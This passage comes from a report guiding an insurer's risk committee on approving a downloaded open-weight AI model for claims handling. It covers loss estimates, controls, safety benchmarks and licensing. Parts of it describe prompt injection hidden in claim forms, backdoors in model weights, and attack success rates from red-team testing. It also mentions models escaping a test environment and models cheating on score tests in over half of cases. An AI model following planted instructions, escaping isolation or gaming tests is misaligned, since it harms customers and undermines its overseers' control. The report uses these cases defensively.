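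For a single risk like this, multiplication gives the same answer as a simulation. The expected yearly loss without vetting is 5% of £1.61 million, or about £81,000. One compromise in 20 costs over £5 million, so the yearly chance of such a loss is 5% of 5%, or 1 in 400.

The lower half of this table repeats the calculation with half the starting chance. Vetting still removes four-fifths of it.

| | Yearly chance of compromise | Expected yearly loss | Chance of losing over £5 million |
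|---|---|---|---|
| Unvetted | 5% | £81,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Vetted | 1% | £16,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Unvetted, lower estimate | 2.5% | £40,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Vetted, lower estimate | 0.5% | £8,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

If the starting chance is 5%, the committee has an easy choice. Vetting costs £40,000, reduces the expected loss by about £65,000 a year, and brings the model within the limit of 1 in 1,000.

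At a starting chance of 2.5%, vetting saves only about £32,000 a year, £8,000 less than it costs, so the data scientist could correctly say that it no longer pays for itself. Vetting breaks even at a starting chance of about 3.1%. But even at 2.5%, the unvetted model's risk is 1 in 800, which still breaches the limit.

The board's risk appetite is the deciding factor in this case because the board set its limit to guard against a single very bad year, which the average loss does not show. The insurer's customers make the same choice when they pay more in premiums than they can expect to claim, because an uninsured fire could ruin them. Here the insurer would pay a net £8,000 a year to make a very bad year less likely.

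The unvetted model is within the limit only if the starting chance is 2% or less. Between 2% and 3.1%, vetting loses money on average, but the insurer must vet the model or reduce the risk some other way to stay within its limit. Above 10%, even the vetted model is over the limit. The committee needs to know whether the chance could be below 2% or above 10%, but not whether it is 4% or 6%, because the answer is the same for both.

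The effect of vetting is as uncertain as the starting chance. Suppose vetting only halved the 5%, perhaps because the checks caught malicious files but missed flaws in the software that runs the model. Vetting would then save about £40,000 a year, roughly what it costs, and leave the model over the limit at 1 in 800.

### Where would the 5% come from?

The yearly chance of harm is the number of organisations harmed by a downloaded model in a year, divided by the number that run one. Nobody has published either figure. Companies don't know how many models their own staff have downloaded, and download counts on model hubs are little help because attackers can inflate them, as the Open-OSS attackers almost certainly did.

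Few companies disclose incidents unless the law requires it. A company that reports stolen passwords may not mention that the thief got in through a model, or may never find out.

The rough count of one malicious model in 8,000 on Hugging Face is a poor substitute for the invented 5%. At that rate, if the insurer's staff download ten models a year, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 1 in 800. That is a fortieth of the 5%, but it assumes that staff choose models at random. In practice they look at what is popular, and the malicious Open-OSS repository reached the top of the trending list. The count also leaves out malicious models the scanner missed, flaws in the software that runs the model, and fraudsters who hide instructions in claim forms.

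Past figures also go out of date quickly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that attackers constantly adapt to new defences, whereas a storm doesn't change course when a homeowner fits stronger shutters. If most companies started rejecting pickle files, attackers would probably put more effort into fake scripts like the Open-OSS one.

Developers' own tests don't fill the gap. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family's evaluations met all four practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

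The insurer's one year of running local models without trouble is almost no evidence that the risk is low, though the data scientist may cite it. Even if 50 similar insurers had each had a clean year, the true chance of trouble in a given year could plausibly be as high as 6%. It would take about 150 clean years, across all companies, to be reasonably confident that it was below 2%. An insurance trade body could collect that many reports fairly quickly, though some members might have had a break-in without noticing.

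### Asking experts for a range

Without data, the insurer has to ask people with relevant knowledge for estimates. Four might be enough: the CISO, an outside security consultant, the engineer who runs the claims system, and one of the insurer's actuaries, who has experience estimating rare losses. The data scientist and the head of claims can supply facts, but they shouldn't provide estimates because they want the project approved.

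A facilitator starts by defining the event. "Serious compromise" might mean that an outsider gets access to customer records or the claims system through the model, its files or its software. Without a shared definition, the consultant may count every infected laptop while the actuary counts only disasters. Everyone then reads the same few pages of evidence, including the reasons to doubt it.

The facilitator could ask people to imagine 1,000 insurers like this one, each running the unvetted model for a year, and say how many would suffer a serious compromise. Each person writes down their answers alone, because people who hear the CISO's number first tend to stay close to it. Everyone gives the lowest number they would find believable, then the highest, then a best estimate, because people who start with a best estimate often set the range by just adding a little on either side.

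They do the same for the size of the loss. Most people's 90% ranges are too narrow, and a bet helps to show this. The expert chooses whether to win £100 if the loss falls within their range or if they draw a white ball from a bag of nine white balls and one black. Someone who prefers the bag isn't 90% sure and should widen the range.

Then they compare answers and explain their reasons. The engineer may know that the server can't reach the internet, which would change the consultant's mind. Afterwards everyone revises their answers in private. They shouldn't know about the 2% and 3.1% thresholds until they have finished, because it is easy to nudge an estimate across one.

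According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), breaking a risk down into steps can reveal bottlenecks where a control would do the most good, even before anyone adds numbers. The paper also argues that a numerical prediction is easier to prove wrong than one that uses a word like "significantly", so people can learn from their mistakes.

Suppose the four experts' best estimates are 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%. Reporting only the average, about 4.6%, would hide a tenfold disagreement. Running the calculation for each expert is more useful. The unvetted model is within the limit only on the 1% estimate, while the vetted model is within it on all four, though only just at 10%. The committee could therefore choose vetting with some confidence even though its experts disagree.

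That confidence also depends on the loss range. If the top of the range were £10 million instead of £5 million, about 14% of compromises would cost over £5 million, up from 5%. With a 1% yearly chance of compromise, the vetted model would then breach the limit, with about a 1 in 700 chance each year of a loss over £5 million. The facilitator should probably spend as long on the worst plausible loss as on the yearly chance of compromise.

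### Presenting the result

The way the CISO writes a probability affects how large it seems. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that people perceived the same risk as lowest when it was written as a percentage and highest when it was written as "1 in x". The CISO's "1 in 400" may therefore seem larger than the data scientist's "0.25%", although the two are equal. The experiments tested risks only down to 0.1%, and the difference may shrink for smaller ones.

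Sutherland and colleagues note that the "1 in x" form also makes people more likely to misjudge which of two risks is larger, because a larger x means a smaller risk. For their second experiment, they rewrote each likelihood as a number out of 500. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* advises people who write guides for medical patients to name the group and the period of time as well.

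For the invented 5% case, the CISO could write:

> If 10,000 insurers like ours each ran this model for a year without vetting it, we would expect about 500 to suffer a serious compromise and 25 to lose more than £5 million. With vetting, we would expect about 100 compromises and 5 losses of that size. Our limit is 10 such losses. These figures are the judgement of four people, whose estimates of compromises without vetting ranged from 100 to 1,000.

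Directors can compare 25, 5 and 10 without any arithmetic. The last two sentences matter as much as the figures, because a director who remembers only "25 in 10,000" may think it came from counting actual cases.

### Do numbers change what boards decide?

Nobody seems to have properly tested whether directors respond differently to figures than to words or colours. *Data Driven Approaches to Cybersecurity Governance for Board Decision-Making* (Modi, Kuzminykh and Ghita, 2023) reviewed 21 academic papers and 8 industry articles published between 2005 and 2022. It found few measures or models that boards could use in language they understand. It reports no experiment comparing these formats and leaves the effect of such methods on boards to future research.

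The closest evidence comes from studies of the public. In experiments by Sutherland and colleagues, the better labels helped people compare risks, but people still tended to prefer reducing a flood's impact to reducing its likelihood, whichever format they saw. Clearer numbers may improve a committee's understanding without changing its decision. Plain explanations of secure computing had that effect on people in a study by McCall and colleagues.

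Directors may also find FAIR hard to follow. Modi and colleagues quote a consultancy's view that it "confuses decision-makers who have no thorough understanding of technology". That is an opinion rather than a test result, and an insurer's board would probably cope better than most. The directors need the result, the limit and the two or three assumptions that could reverse the conclusion, but they don't need to see the method.

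Other critics object to the inputs. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) builds on FAIR and praises its transparency, but says that even extended versions rely on inputs that may be unavailable or hard to check. FAIR guides written for AI have the same problem. Lebo's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* sorts the risks into five groups, including unapproved AI and hosting a model, and tells organisations to use their own data or their industry's. Hardly any such data exists for downloaded models. Lebo works for Safe Security, whose business is measuring cyber risk.

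These objections apply just as much to verbal ratings and risk matrices, since someone who calls a risk "amber" has also judged how likely it is. A number has the advantage that a director can ask where it came from.

### When a number would mislead

Some harms don't convert well into money. *Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) credits FAIR with showing uncertainty openly, but criticises it for counting only financial loss. If a thief published customers' medical claims, the insurer's compensation bill would be only part of the harm, and most of the rest would fall on the customers. A paper that gives only the £1.61 million average leaves out that harm, so the CISO should describe it separately, with the number of people affected.

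A precise figure can also make a guess look like a measurement. Multiplying 5% by the mean gives £80,690, but "roughly £80,000, and possibly anywhere from £16,000 to £160,000" better reflects the uncertainty. The limit needs the same caution because the difference between 1 in 800 and 1 in 1,000 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. A model at 1 in 1,100 therefore isn't clearly safer than one at 1 in 900.

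For some risks, there isn't enough evidence to give even a range. Nobody has confirmed a deliberate backdoor in a major developer's official release, and experts asked how likely one is in a given year might answer anything from one in a hundred to one in a million. Averaging those answers would produce a figure that nobody has good reason to believe. The CISO should tell the committee that the chance is unknown, and explain how much damage a backdoored model could do with the access the insurer plans to give it.

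## What should a risk committee be asked to approve?

A risk committee should approve one use of one model, under named controls and until a fixed date. It can do this only if the paper it receives offers a choice. If the insurer's committee merely notes a warning about the claims model, the claims team carries on as before without anyone having decided that it should.

### Five options

This table uses the invented figures for the insurer's claims model.

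| Option | Cost | Benefit | Residual risk | Likely staff response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid downloaded models | The £300,000 saving, plus searches to enforce the ban | No local servers to protect | Hidden use that nobody logs | Most comply; some use their own computers |
| Use a hosted model | The provider's bill | The provider patches and monitors the model | Records leave the insurer; the provider can change or withdraw the model | Most comply if the service does the job |
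| Allow only vetted models from an internal store | About £40,000 a year for vetting, plus running costs | Most of the saving; records stay in-house | Backdoors and software flaws that vetting misses | Most comply if approval is quick |
| Allow unvetted models in isolation, without sensitive data | A separate machine and someone to maintain it | Staff can try a new model the same day | A flaw in the isolation; real data that someone copies in | They welcome it, then ask to connect real data |
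| Accept unrestricted use | Nothing at first | The whole saving, without delay | A 1 in 400 yearly chance of losing over £5 million on this model alone | They welcome it and keep few records |

The committee can combine these options, and might allow vetted models for live claims and isolated ones for experiments, with a hosted model as a fallback. It can't choose unrestricted use, because its risk of 1 in 400 exceeds the board's limit of 1 in 1,000. The paper should still list that option, because it is the insurer's current position if nobody has made a rule.

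A ban may be right for a firm with nobody to look after a server, but it can be less cautious than it looks. The insurer could partly enforce a ban by blocking model hubs on its network. An employee who likes the local model could still run a small one on a personal laptop and paste claims into it. The insurer would have no logs of this and couldn't wipe the laptop. Nobody seems to have measured how often bans have this effect. It is probably more likely when a ban removes a tool that people rely on, so a committee that chooses a ban should approve an alternative at the same meeting.

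The usual alternative is a hosted model. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the provider of such a model controls every point of access and can add content filters. The insurer might also keep part of the saving by having a company such as Cloudflare host an open-weight model.

A fair paper must also include the risks of hosted models. Claims records leave the insurer, planted instructions can still work, and the provider may withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Customers can't normally confirm which model answered them. A provider could send requests to a cheaper model, and an intruder on its servers could alter the replies, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve can prove which model produced a reply, but in tests it needed about 72 times as much computing as running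 the model normally. For now, the insurer would have to rely on its contract and its own tests.

An internal store is a server that holds approved copies of models, and every other machine loads models only from there. Its main weakness is delay. In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security describes people rushing to adopt AI who are "not fully inspecting" what they bring in. If approval takes three months, the claims team will be under the same pressure to rush. The committee could set a target, such as ten working days for a model from a well-known developer, and ask every quarter whether the security team met it.

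Isolated experiments give staff a legitimate way to try unvetted models. Problems tend to start when an experiment goes well and someone connects the model to real claims. At that point, the insurer should delete the experimental copy and put a fresh download through vetting.

### What each control does

A CISO could read the second column of this table aloud to directors. The engineers need the detail below it.

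| Control | In plain words | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded source and version | We know where the model came from and exactly which copy we run. | Swapped files and reused names | A publisher who was dishonest from the start |
| Cryptographic signing | We can check who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. | Tampered copies and impostors | A dishonest publisher or a stolen signing key |
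| Safe file formats | We accept only model files that hold data and no programs. | Hidden code in the weights file | Backdoors, and code elsewhere in the download |
| Scanning | We search the files for signs of an attack before anyone opens them. | Known malware | New malware and many backdoors |
| Isolation | We run the model on a machine with nothing else worth stealing. | The spread of an attack to other systems | Theft of whatever the model itself can reach |
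| Limits on network access and tools | The model can see and do only what the task needs. | Leaks and harmful actions, whatever the cause | Bad decisions within the task |
| Monitoring | We record what the model does, and someone investigates anything odd. | The time an attack goes unnoticed | Harm done before anyone notices |
| A way to withdraw the model | We can switch it off today and still handle claims. | The length of an incident | Data that a thief already has |

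**Source and version.** The record should include the hub account, the repository, the exact revision and a hash of every file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Staff download the model once, and the insurer's servers load only the stored copy, after checking its hashes. Because the servers no longer fetch anything from the hub, an attacker who takes over the publisher's old account name can't use it to send them altered files. Some models include program files that download more material when they run, so the security team should also load the model once with the internet disconnected to see whether it still works.

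The publisher signs a model by using a private key, which nobody else should have, to produce a signature from the hashes. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The insurer needs to get that public key from somewhere other than the download page, since an impostor could publish a fake key beside a fake model. The insurer's security team can also sign each model that passes vetting. If the servers load only models with that signature, a model that an employee copies straight from a hub won't start.

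The insurer should accept only safetensors or GGUF files and leave "trust_remote_code" off. If a good model exists only as a pickle file, someone can convert it, but only on an isolated machine, because converting it means opening it. Reviewers should also check the small files, including conversation templates like the ones that set off malware in two GGUF models in November.

The team should scan the model's files, ideally with two scanners, and count any file that a scanner can't read as a failure. It should also compare the weights with the official release to look for backdoors.

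**Isolation.** Containers, the cheapest common method, share the operating system of the computer they run on, so a flaw in that system can let a program escape. A virtual machine is stronger because it has its own operating system, and a separate computer is stronger still. The account that loads the model should have no administrator rights and no saved logins. Isolation can fail even at a leading developer. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July, though they were far more capable than a claims assistant.

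**Network access and tools.** Restricting these is probably the most valuable control in the table, because it works even if nobody knows whether the fault is a backdoor, a planted instruction or an accidental error. The insurer's firewall should block every outgoing connection except those on an approved list. A small program between the model and the database should give the model only the claim that a handler has open. Ordinary software has to enforce these limits, because a model can disregard a written instruction to leave other records alone.

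**Monitoring.** Useful logs record each request, answer, blocked connection and use of a tool. They will contain customers' details, so they need the same protection as the claims database.

**Withdrawal.** The insurer needs a list of every machine that runs the model, someone who can switch it off without calling a meeting, and another way to process claims. The newsletter siliconsandstudio suggests that boards track how long it takes to replace a model, measured under stress. The claims team could measure this by turning the model off on a busy morning.

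### Guidance from industry and governments

Scovetta (2026) announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA that October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security reported that the guidance sorts risks into five categories and 30 more specific types. The categories are cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias.

A security team writing the paper can easily forget the last two. A claims handler may stop checking the model's answers after a month of good ones. A model might also query claims from some groups of customers more often than others, which could break discrimination law even without an attacker.

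The two companies advise organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", which means confirming what a file is before testing what it does. They argue that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Checking provenance first also saves work. If the insurer spends two weeks testing a model on several hundred old claims and then can't establish where the model came from, it will know only how an unidentified file handled those claims.

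One recommendation for unsigned models is to record their integrity as an open risk. An organisation can still use such a model, but it must include the doubt in its list of risks and make someone responsible for it. This seems better than rejecting every unsigned model or treating a missing signature as unimportant. The insurer's community-modified copy would certainly have such an entry.

Checks before deployment can't remove every problem, so the guidance also recommends that organisations watch afterwards for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new kinds of misuse and new vulnerabilities. An attacker may act before a model can be retrained, so the companies favour controls that staff can update quickly, such as input filters, access restrictions and human oversight.

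Microsoft and NVIDIA both profit when businesses adopt AI, but their advice here mostly slows adoption. The larger limitation is that it leaves the systems around a model, where the insurer's most important controls are, to later papers.

Government guidance is consistent on the main steps. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and its partners, including the UK's NCSC, advise organisations to inspect an imported model in a secure development area before running it in their normal systems. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations keep monitoring the pre-trained models they build on and plan for failures in high-risk third-party AI.

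### What a published safety score can tell the committee

On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools that developers and businesses can use to test a model, train it to correct weaknesses, and retest it. NVIDIA built it with Microsoft and members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition that NVIDIA started in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine. IT之家's *助力 AI 管控* reports that Cisco's contributions included tools for tracing a model's origin and checking its use of other software.

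The company Artificial Analysis uses the Microsoft and NVIDIA risk list in its Safety Index, a public ranking of open-weight and closed models. The index tests legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing everything. The insurer could then choose a high-scoring model and discover only after deploying it that it refuses to summarise a claim about an assault.

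Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for developers and governments, launched a separate tracker on the same day. Twelve of its 17 tests come from work with NVIDIA. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps control of the findings.

One of its results matters directly to the insurer. Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that models had to read, and tried up to 15 times. The attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A difference that large is a good reason not to let Nemotron read claim forms from the public while it has access to other customers' records.

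Open-weight models generally did worse, but there were exceptions. In a test of whether models cheat to get a good score, open-weight models from NVIDIA, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 50.9% and 62.8% of cases. A committee should therefore look up how the model it is considering did on the test that most resembles its intended use.

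A model with a fair overall grade could still have a poor rating for security. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, grades more than 40 models from A to F, and each grade combines separate ratings for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* points out that many security tests also assume the attacker is the person typing. Such tests miss a fraudster who never talks to the model and only sends in a form.

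Even the right test covers only the copy the testers used, and it can miss a backdoor. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) adds that benchmarks tend to ignore how an organisation will use a model, which makes their results less meaningful for a particular task. A model that follows planted instructions 94% of the time may do little harm if it can read only one claim and has no tools. One that follows them 2% of the time could do a great deal of harm if it has access to the whole database, especially if a fraudster can keep submitting forms.

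### Licence and indemnity

None of these scores shows whether the insurer is allowed to use the model. In *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley treats the licence as the first legal question, because developers of open-weight models increasingly write their own terms. These terms may restrict commercial use, cap the volume of use, require the developer's branding, or forbid using the model's answers to train a competing model.

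The insurer's lawyers should check the licence against the claims team's planned use and any use it may want next year. A licence that allows an internal assistant may set more conditions for a customer chatbot. If the model is a modified copy, the lawyers should also check the original model's licence, because the person who modified it may have had no right to republish it on more generous terms. Cooley advises tracing the licensing history of any model that comes through an intermediary.

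An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, such as the copyright cover that some providers of hosted models offer. An organisation that hosts its own model may have none, even for losses caused by inaccurate or discriminatory answers. The organisation can review outputs before they reach customers and ask whether its liability insurance covers losses they cause. It could also pay a company to host the open-weight model under a contract that includes some protection.

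The insurer may get less information about a model than it expects, because the EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some of the duty to supply technical documentation to businesses that use them. These providers must still publish a summary of their training content.

Cooley also recommends a contingency plan in case a model's terms, availability or legal status changes. The switch-off test would cover most of this if someone also monitors for those changes.

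### How other organisations approve models

Few organisations have published how they approve models, and most that have are technology companies describing their own products. NVIDIA assesses its products in five steps: specify the use, identify hazards, analyse the risks, reduce them and evaluate the result. It says mature methods exist for safety and security, but that it is difficult to extend them to other kinds of risk so that all the risks can be compared. The insurer would have the same difficulty weighing stolen records against biased decisions.

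Microsoft's process is closer to running an internal store, because Microsoft decides which outside models to offer customers. Before adding DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft had people attack the model to find weaknesses, ran automated tests of its behaviour and reviewed its security, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*. Microsoft also tells customers that no scan detects every malicious action and that they must decide which model providers to trust. A model's presence in a large catalogue is therefore useful evidence, but the insurer still has to approve its own use of the model.

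Neither account includes results, such as how many models the process rejected or whether incidents became rarer. The insurer could easily record its own by tracking how many models staff requested, how many failed and why, the average wait, and how many unapproved models each search of its machines found. If the wait and the number of unapproved models rise together, the process is probably too slow.

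PuppyGraph, a data software company, warns that a list of models is only a catalogue unless each entry links to test findings, versions, monitoring results and approvals. The insurer can start by keeping these links in a spreadsheet, as long as the decision paper and acceptance record identify the exact copy of the model.

### A one-page decision paper

In this example, the community-modified copy failed vetting because nobody could identify who altered it. The security team proposes the original developer's official release instead. The figures are invented.

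| Item | Local AI model for claims handling |
|---|---|
| Request | Run an open-weight model on our own server from 1 February to 31 July 2027, to summarise claims and recommend decisions. |
| Benefit | About £260,000 in a full year (£300,000 saved on the hosted model, less £40,000 for vetting). Customers' records would stay on our systems. |
| Risk 1 | The software that runs the model may have flaws that nobody has fixed. A criminal might use one to read customers' records. We would suspend claims handling and perhaps notify customers. *Evidence: shown in a laboratory.* |
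| Risk 2 | The model reads forms from the public. A fraudster might hide instructions in one, and the model could then recommend a false claim. We would lose money if the handler missed it. *Evidence: shown in a laboratory; hosted models have this risk too.* |
| Risk 3 | We cannot fully check what the model learned. It might contain a backdoor that favours certain claims. We would pay those claims and might not notice for months. *Evidence: shown in a laboratory for altered copies; no confirmed case in an official release.* |
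| Size of the risk | Our advisers put the yearly chance of losing over £5 million at about 1 in 2,000 (range 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000). Our limit is 1 in 1,000. If the worst losses are twice what we expect, the chance is about 1 in 700. We have no estimate for Risk 3. |
| Options | A. Keep the hosted model, with no saving. B. Pay a provider to host the open-weight model, for part of the saving; records still leave our systems. C. Run the official release after vetting. D. Run the modified copy unvetted, at 1 in 400. |
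| Recommendation | C, if the model passes our test on old claims and an actuary confirms the worst-loss estimate first. The server has no internet access, the model sees one claim at a time, and a handler approves every payment. |
| Risk owner | Head of claims |
| Expiry | 31 July 2027 |
| Reopen if | Anyone changes the model, its data or its tools; a serious flaw has no fix after 14 days; the server tries to contact an unapproved address; the licence or law changes; or the engineer who maintains the server leaves. |

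The committee could sensibly choose option B. The insurer would save less, but it wouldn't need an engineer to patch the server. If every option except the recommended one is absurd, the paper gives directors no more choice than a warning does.

Approval is conditional on the actuary's check because the result could reverse the recommendation. If the chance of losing over £5 million turns out to be 1 in 700, the claims team can't start, and the paper returns to the committee with stronger controls or a different option.

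### The acceptance record

The record should be short enough for everyone to read before signing it.

> On 20 January 2027 the risk committee approved option C for claims handling until 31 July 2027. The approval covers only the model version and file hashes in the attached list. The committee accepts that a criminal could still steal customers' records through this system, and that nobody can rule out a backdoor. It relied on an estimate of about a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a loss over £5 million. The head of claims owns the risk and pays for the controls. By 29 January, the actuary will confirm the worst-loss estimate and the CISO will confirm that the controls work. The model will not start until both have confirmed. The CISO may switch it off at any time without asking for permission. The finance director preferred option B because only one engineer can maintain the server. The chair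 of the risk committee, the head of claims and the CISO (for the estimate and controls only) signed this record.

The finance director's objection belongs in the record because it gives the committee something to check at renewal. If the insurer still has only one engineer in July, option B may be the better choice. The security team can also enforce the expiry date by setting the servers to reject the model's signature after 31 July, so the model stops unless the committee renews its approval.
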